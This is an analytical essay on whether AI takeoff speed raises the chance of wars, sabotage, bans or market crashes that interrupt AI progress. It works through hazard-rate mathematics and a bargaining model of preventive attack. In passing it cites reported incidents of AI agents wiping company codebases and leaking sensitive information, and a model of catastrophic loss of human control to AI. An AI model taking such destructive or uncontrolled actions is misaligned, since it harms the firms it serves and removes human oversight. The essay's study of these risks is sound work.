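# Shocks that become more likely as AI capability accelerates

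## How AI progress could cause the disruptions that interrupt it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating parts of AI research to far exceeding human experts. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or a few years. It might go that quickly because AI systems that can do AI research help to build better systems, which then do the research better still. Several groups have built mathematical models of this feedback loop in which progress depends on chips, money, researchers and ideas. A real takeoff could also be interrupted by war, export controls, turmoil in bond markets or political backlash, and there is a fair case that these interruptions become more likely the further and faster it goes.

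Authors differ on where the period starts and ends. Tom Davidson, whose compute-centric model Open Philanthropy published in 2023, measured from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. The median in his simulations was about three years, with a tenth of them under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's endpoint is either AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks or superintelligence. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the group's milestones and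 assumes eighteen months from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI at full speed. On his path, the first half of the distance takes about fifteen of those months and the second half about three.

A *shock* is a sudden event outside the normal course of research and investment that changes the pace of AI progress by weeks or more. Shocks can slow progress, as when an invasion closes chip factories, or speed it up, as when a government crash programme doubles a lab's budget overnight. A failed training run is not a shock, because labs have those routinely. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a shock occurs, given the situation at that moment. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month, sustained for a year, gives a probability of about 11 percent. His example is an AI catastrophe, but the same calculation applies to a blockade.

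A *capability-triggered shock* is one that would have been less likely, or would have come later, if AI had progressed more slowly. For example, a government might bomb a data centre because of the model being trained there. With slower AI, it would have had no reason to attack, or no reason yet. An earthquake that wrecks a chip plant doesn't qualify, because it would have happened on the same day even if AI research had stopped in 2015. The two events could still do similar damage to AI progress, in both chips destroyed and months lost.

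Many shocks would be only partly caused by AI progress. According to the essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a shooting war over the island would probably destroy much of its chip manufacturing, and the main effect would be that everyone loses access to Taiwanese production. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI boom, and a war could start for reasons unrelated to chips. But a government that expects AI to determine the balance of power has one more reason to think about those factories. If that reason raised the probability of war by a tenth, AI progress would be partly responsible for a war, but much less so than the older dispute.

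### What three takeoff models assume

Three prominent quantitative models of takeoff do not include wars, trade cut-offs or market crashes. Two of them make a small allowance for bans.

Davidson's model is the oldest. Its central quantity is effective compute, meaning the amount of computation that goes into the largest training run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

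In Davidson's framework, the speed of progress is the sum of the growth rates of the three factors. Progress slows for technical or economic reasons: diminishing returns to research, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and limits on how quickly spending can rise. Davidson lists the framework's notable limitations, including that it leaves out data, assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort, and ignores the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. The list does not mention wars, embargoes, crashes or bans.

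*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, leaves out disruptions caused by AI progress because of how it is designed. A single benevolent planner runs the world economy and chooses how much to invest in chips and research to maximise the value of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner foresees everything. Because the planner has no rivals, the model cannot represent attacks or embargoes. It also has no prices or interest rates, so it cannot represent a market crash. An optional extension adds uncertainty, but only about how much computation it takes to automate work. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic behaviour among AI firms, but its list of limitations does not mention strategic behaviour among states.

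*GATE* lets users tax hardware and cap large training runs to mimic regulation. These options can help estimate how much a given rule would slow automation, but not when a government would impose it, because the user imposes the rule and nothing in the simulated economy causes it.

The AI Futures Model comes closest to addressing the problem. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how growth in inputs may slow because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy. The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials had also implied that its forecasters were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns. In its mid-2026 update, the group admits that they had not thought much about this and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. All its forecasts are now conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes government intervention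 to slow AI down. The group considers such a forecast more informative than one that tries to guess how likely various slowdowns are.

The forecasters also use their judgement to adjust the model's output, and the main adjustments they describe are technical too. Eli Lifland moves his dates later to account for unknown errors in the model and shortages of data. Brendan Halstead gives a quarter of his simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, to allow for research steps that must happen in sequence. The new version explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, so users can test policies that take computing power away from AI development, but again they have to supply the policies themselves.

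The group's formal model of takeoff includes no shocks provoked by AI progress, which is a little odd because the group expects them. It wrote the scenario AI 2027, and its members run tabletop exercises that play out the arrival of advanced AI. By their account, cyberattacks always occur in these games, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have ended in a third world war. They also think major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer, and expect governments to consider extreme moves after that. These views imply a hazard rate that rises with capability. The games are weak evidence, because they reflect what the players found plausible on the day, and people who sign up for an exercise about superintelligence may be drawn to dramatic outcomes.

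### Where a shock would enter, and why the omission matters

Finding a place for shocks in these models is not hard. Most of them would act on one of four quantities.

Compute is the obvious target for an attack. Destroying nine tenths of the chips available for the largest training run would cut its effective compute by one order of magnitude. In Davidson's simplest calculation, before he adds the effects of automation, AI has to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute at half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. At that rate, the attack would set progress back two years, less whatever time the owner regained by replacing the chips early.

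A credit freeze stops AI spending from growing and may shrink it. Researchers can leave, lose their visas or be conscripted. A moratorium leaves a company its chips, money and staff but forbids it to use them to train models.

The damage from losing researchers or computing power depends on how far an AI takeoff has progressed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes a milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which all human researchers become obsolete. In the model, coding labour also matters less as the supply of computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck. If the model is right, a wave of resignations would do most of its damage early in a takeoff, while an attack on data centres would still do substantial damage later.

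Leaving shocks out of a forecast of AI progress is defensible when, like earthquakes, they don't become more likely as AI advances. Forecasting the technology is hard enough without also forecasting politics, and readers can lower the forecast afterwards to allow for such shocks. If a shock has a constant 1 percent chance of happening each month, a takeoff lasting eighteen months has about a one in six chance of being hit, and a takeoff lasting five years has about a 45 percent chance. The correction is simple, and it favours fast takeoffs because they are exposed for less time.

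Leaving shocks out of a forecast and correcting for them afterwards does not work if AI progress itself makes shocks more likely, because the size of the correction then depends on the path that AI takes, and nobody can work it out without going back into the model. A fast takeoff has fewer months in which something can go wrong, but those months may be far more dangerous, so it could need a larger correction than a slow one. On a path like Gan's, half of the capability gain arrives in the last three months. The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" also becomes a worse guide to the real world as the forecast progress gets more dramatic, because more dramatic progress would alarm more people. If the link between progress and shocks turns out to be weak, the conditional forecasts are fine as they stand, but the models assume this, and whether it is true is an empirical question.

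### What people react to

"AI progress" covers at least three things that might provoke somebody, and they don't always move together.

Some disruptions are reactions to what AI systems have already done, as when a regulator halts deployment after a damaging incident. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, collects early cases of agents leaking sensitive information, agents wiping company codebases, and tools disrupting commercial platforms. Jackson expects damaging incidents to become persistent as firms put unpredictable agents into already complicated systems. Capability is only part of the cause, because the same agents under better controls would have provoked fewer regulators to act. In a survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms claimed to have mature controls on autonomous agents.

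People also react to AI capabilities they expect soon. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. If Russia has none and hears that America will have them next year, it can surrender or try something desperate to destroy the programme first. If America already has the bomb and learns that Russia is a year away, it may be tempted to strike while it still has the advantage. In both cases, the danger comes before the feared weapon exists. A breakthrough that nobody hears about would not cause this reaction, because it depends on what people believe. Those beliefs can be false, so a chief executive who exaggerates progress to investors could frighten a foreign general as much as a real breakthrough could.

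The size of the AI build-out can also cause disruptions, through its effects on chips, electricity, borrowing and jobs. A family living next to a data centre minds the power bill however capable the model inside is. Jackson notes that the displacement of workers, if it goes far enough, could escalate into a violent backlash like those of some earlier technological revolutions. A debt crisis is harder to classify. Lenders may panic because AI has disappointed them, and slower progress would have brought that panic on sooner. Such a crash is capability-triggered only if earlier rapid progress attracted the lending, and that would have to be shown.

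### Three tests, and an invented case

To judge whether AI progress triggered a shock or merely coincided with it, one can ask whether the event would plausibly have happened at that time if AI had progressed more slowly. This test follows from the definition of a capability-triggered shock. The actor's stated reason helps to answer the question, as does the event's timing relative to both AI news and rival causes. Some shocks have no single actor. A market crash, for example, involves thousands of sellers with different motives, so timing matters more as evidence.

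In an invented case, a company named Larch announces on 3 March a model that can finish a month-long research project unaided, and says it is training a stronger one. On 14 March saboteurs blow up the substation that feeds the data centre where the stronger model is being trained, stopping the training run for ten weeks. The police arrest two agents of a rival state's intelligence service. The two states have been quarrelling over fishing rights since January. Over the previous two years, the same service has also damaged four other substations, which fed towns and a port.

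The rival government denies everything, which tells us very little. Then prosecutors find a written order telling the agents to stop Larch's spring training run. A private order is better evidence of motive than a public statement, because its author wasn't writing for the public. It could still be misleading, since intelligence officers have budgets to defend and may cite AI because that helps get operations approved that year.

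The timing, eleven days after the announcement, is weak evidence of a link. If AI companies announce something large every fortnight, nearly four days in five fall within eleven days after an announcement. The preparations are more revealing. The agents rented a house near the substation in October, so they can't have been reacting to what Larch showed in March, though they may well have been reacting to what their service expected Larch to have by spring. The fishing dispute also came after October, so it did not start the operation, even if it made somebody readier to approve the last step.

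The service had already hit four substations and would probably have hit a fifth even if AI had been two years behind. But it would have had less reason to choose this one, because there would have been no such training run to stop, and a town or a port would have served its old purposes just as well. The sabotage campaign therefore has other causes, while the ten-week halt at Larch is very likely capability-triggered. Without the written order, that conclusion would be much less certain, since the agents might have picked the substation because it was new, badly guarded and close to a road.

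## Writing the chance of a shock as a function of takeoff stage and speed

A forecaster has to work from the state of AI progress to the chance that somebody does something drastic next month, whereas the police in the Larch case could start from a wrecked substation and work back to a motive. A small model can show what that chance depends on, and why two people who accept the same list of dangers can disagree about whether those dangers are more likely to occur during a faster takeoff.

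Let C be a capability index that is 0 when the takeoff begins and 1 when it ends. Let v be the speed at which C rises and h the hazard rate, both per month. For a steady takeoff, v is 1/18, or about 0.056, if it lasts 18 months and 1/6, or about 0.167, if it lasts six.

### From a monthly hazard to the chance of a shock

Cut the takeoff into short slices, each lasting Δt months. A slice passes without a shock with a probability of about 1 − hΔt. The whole takeoff passes without one only if every slice does, so the probabilities multiply. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches an exponential:

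chance of no shock = exp(−exposure), where exposure = ∫ h dt

*Exposure* is the hazard rate added up over a period. It equals the expected number of shocks in that period, so it can exceed 1. An exposure of 1.08 means an average of 1.08 shocks but only a 66 percent chance of at least one, because some takeoffs would have two or three shocks and others none.

Crossing a small stretch of capability dC takes dC/v months. Putting that in place of dt turns a sum over months into a sum over capability levels:

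exposure = ∫ (h / v) dC, from C = 0 to C = 1

Each stretch of the takeoff contributes to total exposure its hazard, h, multiplied by the time AI spends there. Going faster shortens that time, which lowers exposure unless h rises enough to offset it.

A *level-dependent hazard* depends only on how capable AI is, not on v, the speed at which capability is rising. Since v then appears only in the denominator, a faster takeoff has fewer expected shocks. A *speed-dependent hazard* depends on v itself. If the hazard is proportional to v, the two speeds cancel and every takeoff has the same exposure. If it rises more than proportionally, a faster takeoff has more expected shocks, even though it is over sooner.

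### An illustration with two takeoffs

The following numbers are invented. The 18-month takeoff has the same exposure under each of three hazards, so that only the effect of speed differs. Both takeoffs run at constant speed.

| Hazard rate per month | Exposure over 18 months | Chance of a shock | Exposure over 6 months | Chance of a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04C | 0.36 | 30% | 0.12 | 11% |
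| 0.36v | 0.36 | 30% | 0.36 | 30% |
| 6.48v² | 0.36 | 30% | 1.08 | 66% |

With h = 0.04C, the hazard averages 0.02 a month in both takeoffs, so the fast one, which lasts a third as long, has a third of the exposure. With h = 6.48v², the hazard is 0.02 a month in the slow takeoff and 0.18 in the fast one, so the fast one has three times the exposure despite being shorter. All three hazards predict the same number of shocks in an 18-month takeoff, so we could not tell how dangerous a fast takeoff is by counting shocks in slow ones.

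Real takeoffs probably wouldn't run at constant speed, and the chance of a shock depends on the shape of the path as well as its length. On a path like Gan's, half of the index's rise comes in the last three of 18 months. Under h = 0.04C, this lowers the chance of a shock from 30 percent at constant speed to 21 percent, because AI spends most of the period at low, safe levels. Under h = 6.48v², the chance rises from 30 to 48 percent, and the last three months account for five sixths of the exposure.

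The table also counts only shocks that arrive before the takeoff ends. The six-month takeoff ends twelve months before the slow one would have. If the hazard stayed at 0.04 a month for that year, the fast path's exposure over the full 18 months would be 0.60, which gives a 45 percent chance of a shock, compared with 30 percent on the slow path. There can therefore be fewer shocks during a faster takeoff even while shocks per calendar year go up. Shocks per takeoff is the right measure for judging whether a takeoff will be interrupted, while shocks per calendar year is the right one for judging how turbulent 2029 will be.

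### State risk, step risk and Gan's two hazards

The distinction between dangers that grow with time and dangers that come with progress predates the current takeoff models. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces it to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though some mentions are older. A state risk comes from being in a situation, and it grows the longer the situation lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and the total generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it, which was a large part of why he thought fast hardware progress was undesirable.

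Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both kinds of risk into one equation, which the companion papers of November 2026 share. With the capability index written as C, it is:

hazard rate = [a(C) + b(C) × v] × exp(−S)

Here a(C) is the danger per month of having a model of capability C in use, and b(C) is the danger per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales both dangers down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) separates the two dangers because a model in use has repeated opportunities to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions, so its danger accumulates by the month. The paper treats training a stronger model as dangerous in itself, whether the lab gets there quickly or slowly.

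Without S, the equation divided by v behaves like the first two rows of the table. The a(C) part grows with the time spent at each level, and the b(C) part does not depend on speed. A hazard split evenly between the two parts, such as 0.02C + 0.18v, gives a 30 percent chance of a shock over 18 months and 21 percent over six.

Gan's papers model the hazard of catastrophe from AI itself, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, and not the hazard of a blockade, a market crash or a ban. Gan fits the model to a worked example that takes the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff and assumes that the monthly and per-step dangers are equal at every date. The hazard then rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, a rate that would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. Gan presents this as a scenario rather than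 an estimate, and cites forecasters and surveys with much lower figures. For shocks, only the form of the equation is useful, not these numbers.

With only a monthly term and a per-step term, and no learning, going faster can never raise exposure. That may be reasonable for a training run, but it is a strong assumption about people. A country that loses a tenth of its office jobs over ten years has time to retrain workers and rewrite its tax code. If it loses them in one year, protests could be more than ten times as likely in any given month. To allow for such reactions, the form needs another term that rises faster than v.

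When the hazard includes both a stage term and a speed term, there is a safest speed. If h = 0.04C + 6.48v², a steady takeoff of T months has an exposure of 0.02T + 6.48/T. This is lowest at 18 months, where the chance of a shock is 51 percent. The chance rises to 70 percent at six months, because everyone is reacting to the speed, and also at 54 months, because the world spends so long living with dangerous AI. The 18-month figure depends on the invented coefficients, but any mixture of this kind has a minimum.

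Calendar time also matters through the factor exp(−S). In Gan's calibration, a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard, so a slower takeoff reaches each level better protected. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that delay only adds exposure when this learning is switched off. For shocks, the equivalent of S is preparation. Governments can set up hotlines, utilities can stock spare transformers, and banks can raise capital against loans to data centres, all of which takes months however fast AI advances. If this preparation cut the level-dependent hazard of 0.04C by the same 8.3 percent a month, the chances of a shock would be 13 percent over 18 months and 8 percent over six. The fast takeoff would still be safer, but by five percentage points instead of nineteen.

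### What growth economists found

Growth economists have worked through much of the same mathematics on a longer timescale. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start by assuming that the hazard of human extinction, or something as bad, depends only on the level of technology. They make the same switch from time to technology and reach the same conclusion, that speeding up shortens the risky period. In one of their examples, civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely and faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Staying at any risky level of technology eventually leads to catastrophe, because even a small hazard adds up without limit if it never falls.

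They then let the hazard depend on speed as well. If safety policy stays fixed, it takes the form:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × (speed of A)^ζ

where A is the level of technology. Dividing by speed leaves it with an exponent of ζ − 1. Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it alone if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The three hazards in the table have ζ equal to 0, 1 and 2. The economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" models, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger, implicitly set ζ to 1.

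Stating the disagreement in terms of ζ is useful because AI capability has no agreed unit. Stretching one part of the capability index and squeezing another changes v and how the hazard varies with the level, but it doesn't change ζ, the exponent on speed. Two forecasters could therefore use quite different capability scales and still argue sensibly about whether ζ is above or below 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly favour speed. They add a planner who gives up some consumption for safety, and find that a richer society gives up more, so the hazard can rise and then fall as technology advances. Once the planner starts making these sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers risk even for some values of ζ above 1. According to the abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive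 and possibly high.

That optimism does not transfer directly to wars and embargoes. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the policy response lowers the hazard because the planner is trying to keep everyone alive. In a takeoff, the policy response may itself be the shock, as when a government imposes an emergency moratorium or orders an air strike. A planner also needs time to act, and a takeoff measured in months may not leave enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which their result fails. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology, a large enough acceleration outpaces them and reduces the chance of long-run survival from positive to zero.

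### Thresholds, humps and ceilings

People may not react to AI as smoothly as convenient formulas such as 0.04C imply. The simplest alternative is a threshold. Suppose no rival cares about AI until C reaches 0.8, after which the hazard is 0.1 a month. C is above 0.8 for 3.6 months in a steady 18-month takeoff and 1.2 months in a steady six-month one, so the chances of a shock are 30 and 11 percent, the same as with 0.04C. A forecaster watching the first 80 percent of the slow takeoff would see more than 14 months without a shock and might wrongly conclude that the takeoff carried no risk of one.

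Suppose instead that the hazard depends on a threshold in speed. Institutions can absorb any pace up to 0.1 a month, and above that the hazard is 0.1 a month. A steady 18-month takeoff never exceeds the threshold. A six-month takeoff exceeds it throughout and has a 45 percent chance of a shock. The uneven 18-month path exceeds it only in the final three months and has a 26 percent chance.

Hazards can also fall as capability rises. A *preventive attack* is an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The incentive to make one grows as the rival's AI improves, but disappears once the rival has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position, because an attack would then be hopeless. The hazard is therefore hump-shaped. A crude version sets it at 0.08 a month while C is between 0.5 and 0.75, and zero elsewhere.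 The 18-month takeoff is in that range for 4.5 months and the six-month takeoff for 1.5 months, so the chances of an attack are again 30 and 11 percent.

Because of the hump in the hazard, the effect of a slowdown depends on where in the takeoff it happens. If the 18-month takeoff halted for a year at C = 0.6, this would add 0.96 to its exposure and raise the chance of a shock to 73 percent. The same halt at C = 0.3 would add nothing. This assumes that the rival ignores the halt, but a credible halt could remove its reason for attacking. The hazard would then depend on expected future capability rather than on C alone.

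Some hazards may level off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth under advanced AI, compares an extinction hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption to one that approaches a fixed ceiling. A ceiling is plausible for shocks too, because a government already on a war footing has little room to become more alarmed. If the reaction to speed levels off, exposure stops rising and begins to fall at very high speeds, because the takeoff keeps getting shorter while the hazard stays at its maximum.

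### Response delay

So far the hazard has depended on the current level and speed of AI, but most reactions are slower. The *response delay* is the time between a step in AI progress and the reaction it provokes. Traders can sell within minutes of an announcement, but a legislature has to hold hearings, and an army has to find targets and move equipment. With a delay of d months, the hazard today depends on the level and speed of AI d months ago. If people also ignore whatever happened before the takeoff, the capability-triggered hazard is zero for its first d months.

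A delay in reacting to capability gains lowers the chance of a shock proportionally much more in short takeoffs than in long ones. With h = 0.04C and a three-month delay, the chance drops from 30 to 22 percent for the 18-month takeoff and from 11 to 3 percent for the six-month one. With a six-month delay, the short takeoff finishes before anyone reacts.

A delay before governments react can also reverse which takeoff is more likely to suffer a shock. With no delay, the hazard of 6.48v² gives the six-month takeoff a 66 percent chance of a shock and the slower one 30 percent. A three-month delay narrows this to 42 and 26 percent. At four and a half months the chances are equal, and at six months the fast takeoff has no chance of a shock while the slow one still has 21 percent. Two people could therefore agree on how strongly speed provokes violent reactions and still disagree about which takeoff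 is more likely to be interrupted, because one thinks governments take two months to act and the other thinks six.

Gan's work on agreements between rival countries uses a similar quantity, the response window, which is the time a country has to act after the other secretly breaks a pause. He calculates it as the time the cheating country needs to catch up, minus the delay in putting a response into effect. In his example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the follower would need only 5.74 months two years in. A leader that takes six months to respond would therefore have six months to spare at the start of the pause, but would be too late after two years.

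There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on delay. First, a late reaction still happens, and a war that begins a month after the takeoff ends is still a war, even if it no longer affects how fast AI got there. Second, people act on forecasts. The agents in the Larch case rented their house five months before the announcement, which amounts to a negative delay. Speed doesn't protect a six-month takeoff from a rival that expects it and starts preparing a year ahead, so delay helps most when the speed is a surprise.

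### When the path itself is uncertain

These calculations all assume that the path of C is known, but nobody knows whether a takeoff will last six months or six years. The standard way to include this uncertainty is a doubly stochastic process, or Cox process, named after the statistician David Cox. In this process, AI capability follows a random path, and shocks occur at random along it at the hazard rate the path implies. The chance of no shock is the average of exp(−exposure) over all possible paths.

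Averaging the chance of a shock over the possible takeoffs gives a lower figure than calculating it from their average exposure. Suppose the takeoff is equally likely to last 18 months or six, and h = 6.48v². The chances of a shock are 30 and 66 percent, so the overall chance is 48 percent. The average exposure is 0.72, which would give 51 percent. Using the average exposure always overstates the chance when exposure is uncertain, because extra exposure on an already dangerous path mostly adds further shocks to takeoffs that would have had one anyway.

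The gap here is only three points, but the possible paths may differ much more. Davidson's range runs from ten months to twelve years. With h = 0.04C, the illustration gives a chance of 18 percent for the ten-month takeoff and 94 percent for the twelve-year one. With h = 6.48v², the chances are 48 and 4 percent. The coefficients are invented and are based on different start and end points from Davidson's, so these figures show only the scale of the problem. They suggest that uncertainty about the length of the takeoff can matter as much as the choice of hazard.

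Shocks also cluster in a Cox process, even when none of them causes another. If a takeoff is equally likely to last 18 months or six, and h = 6.48v², a takeoff that has had one shock has a 36 percent chance of having at least one more, against 32 percent if the exposure were known to be 0.72. The chance is higher because the first shock is a sign that the takeoff is probably the fast kind, in which shocks are common. This clustering is easy to confuse with shocks that set off further shocks, and a list of dates would not separate the two.

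That figure ignores the effect of a shock on the pace of AI progress, so the modeled path no longer holds after the first shock. This doesn't change the chance of at least one shock, which depends only on the path progress would follow without interruption. Estimating the number of later shocks requires a model of how the first one changed C.

The same shock can be evidence for a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on which hazard is right. Suppose again that there is a 50 percent chance that this is the six-month takeoff, and that a shock occurs at some point in the takeoff. The shock raises that probability to 69 percent if h = 6.48v², but lowers it to 27 percent if h = 0.04C, because a slower takeoff then leaves more time for a shock to occur.

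## Why a state might attack to stop a rival's AI programme

A government that fears a rival's AI has a motive to attack, but that alone does not explain a war. War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments could usually do better by estimating who would win and signing a treaty that reflects the answer. A state that expected to fall behind could demand a share of the profits from AI or limits on AI's military use. For AI progress to cause a preventive attack, something has to block that kind of deal.

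### A promise that nobody can enforce

Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, two rational states would both prefer some settlement to fighting. Essentially two obstacles can keep them from reaching it. The first is private information, since each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has reason to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which both states can see a deal they like but nothing would make one of them keep it later.

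Preventive war comes from the commitment problem. Suppose two states are equally strong today, but one is building AI that will make it much stronger next year. To avoid an attack, the rising state offers its rival a generous share of whatever they are disputing, this year and every year after. The rival knows that the rising state will be able to break the agreement once it has the AI, and that no court can stop it. Even if the offer is sincere, governments change their minds and lose office. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

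Bargaining theorists later derived a general condition for such deals to fail. Let V be the value of everything the two states could divide, now and in the future. M₁ is what the rising state could secure by fighting, M₂ is what the declining state could secure, and δ is the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of benefit next period. The most the rising state can credibly offer is everything available this period, plus whatever the future holds beyond what it could then take by force. If that is less than M₂, the declining state fights. Rearranging gives:

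δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > V − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures how much power shifts in one period. The right side is the part of V that fighting would waste.

In this theory, the risk of a preventive attack depends on how fast power shifts. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of V, both states are very patient, and AI will increase the rising state's chance of winning from 30 to 70 percent. If this happens in a single step, the rising state's expected value from fighting goes up by 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent of V. That is more than the 20 percent that peace would save, so no believable offer is enough to prevent an attack. If the same shift comes in four equal steps, each adds 8 percent of V, and the rising state can compensate its rival every time. Even a large shift in power therefore need not cause a war if it happens slowly enough.

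The rising state could also limit its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states don't always do this, given that some have set up demilitarised zones or abandoned armament programmes to avoid war. With AI, the difficulty is checking that the limit holds. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and commercial secrets. Miles Brundage is more hopeful about the most advanced systems, partly because states could account for large stocks of chips. But he notes that states took years to negotiate and prepare earlier agreements of this kind, and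 a takeoff lasting months would not leave time to start.

A limit is easier to trust when the rising state has its own reasons to keep it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of game models to include misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. These risks could create conditions for cooperation, because a state that fears its own AI gives up less by slowing down.

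### When an attack would pay

A simplified version of the condition, meant only as an illustration, shows what a government would have to believe before attacking. Set the value of everything in dispute at 1. The government has a chance p of winning a war now, which would cost it c. It believes with probability q that the rival's AI will be decisive and leave it with nothing. If the AI turns out not to be decisive, the rival will offer the least the government would accept, which is p − c. Until the AI arrives, the rival concedes everything, and that is worth 1 − δ. War pays if:

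p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − q)(p − c)

Take p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. At a cost of 0.2, the government must think there is more than a 26 percent chance that the AI will be decisive. At 0.3 it must think the chance is above 44 percent, and at 0.4 war never pays. If governments discount the future at about 5 percent a year, δ = 0.9 means that the AI is roughly two years away. Bringing it closer lowers the belief required:

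| Cost of war | AI two years away | AI one year away | AI six months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.4 | war never pays | 47% | 23% |

The required belief falls because the rival has less time to make concessions before it becomes strong enough to withdraw them.

These low thresholds depend on generous assumptions, above all that victory would permanently end the rival's AI programme. The rival might rebuild its data centres, or have a copy of the model somewhere else. If one victory in five left the programme running and so gained nothing, the 26 percent threshold would rise to 63 percent. If two in five did, war would never be worthwhile.

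The illustration also leaves out the option of attacking later. A government with that option will usually wait, because waiting postpones the losses of a war and the government may learn that the AI is less dangerous than it feared. It therefore tends to delay an attack until the last moment when it would still work. Nobody knows when that is, so a nervous government might attack early.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a government would keep none of the prize under a dominant rival. If it expected to keep a tenth, it would need to be 39 percent confident, rather than 26 percent, to justify attacking. If it expected to keep as much as it could win by fighting, it would have no reason to fight, however confident it was.

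### How likely RAND's researchers think it is

In a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect international stability if rapid progress continued. They defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks, and did not address whether it would arrive. They built a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war, then used three scenarios to consider how that pressure could lead to war.

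They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. This is a judgement based on a framework and scenarios, since there are no past AGI races from which to calculate a rate. They also judged that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. RAND's final report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also concludes that war is unlikely, but it makes the comparison for preventive attacks, which include actions too small to count as a war.

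Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the final report's four key variables: the characteristics of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Each corresponds to part of the simplified condition. The expected shift determines q and how soon the AI arrives, effectiveness determines p, and cost is c. The perceived inevitability of conflict affects what the government expects to keep if it loses the race. A state that expects a dominant rival to leave it alone has much less reason to attack than one that expects extortion.

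According to the final report, preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders may feel they have time to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, infers that the risk of conflict depends largely on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world. Experts who persuade governments to take AGI seriously may therefore also make them more willing to use force.

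The simplified condition gives one reason to accept the ranking of the two motives and one reason to doubt it. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, and may be able to use it to improve the odds of a successful attack. If the rival's AI is two years away and the cost of attacking is 0.2, raising the chance of success, p, from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the required confidence that the rival will get AGI from 26 to 7 percent. But a state that loses its monopoly still has its own AGI. If it expected to keep half the prize once the rival caught up, it would need to be 44 percent confident that the rival would do so. The ranking is plausible if AGI quickly makes attacks less costly and more effective, but harder to accept if armed forces need years to use the technology.

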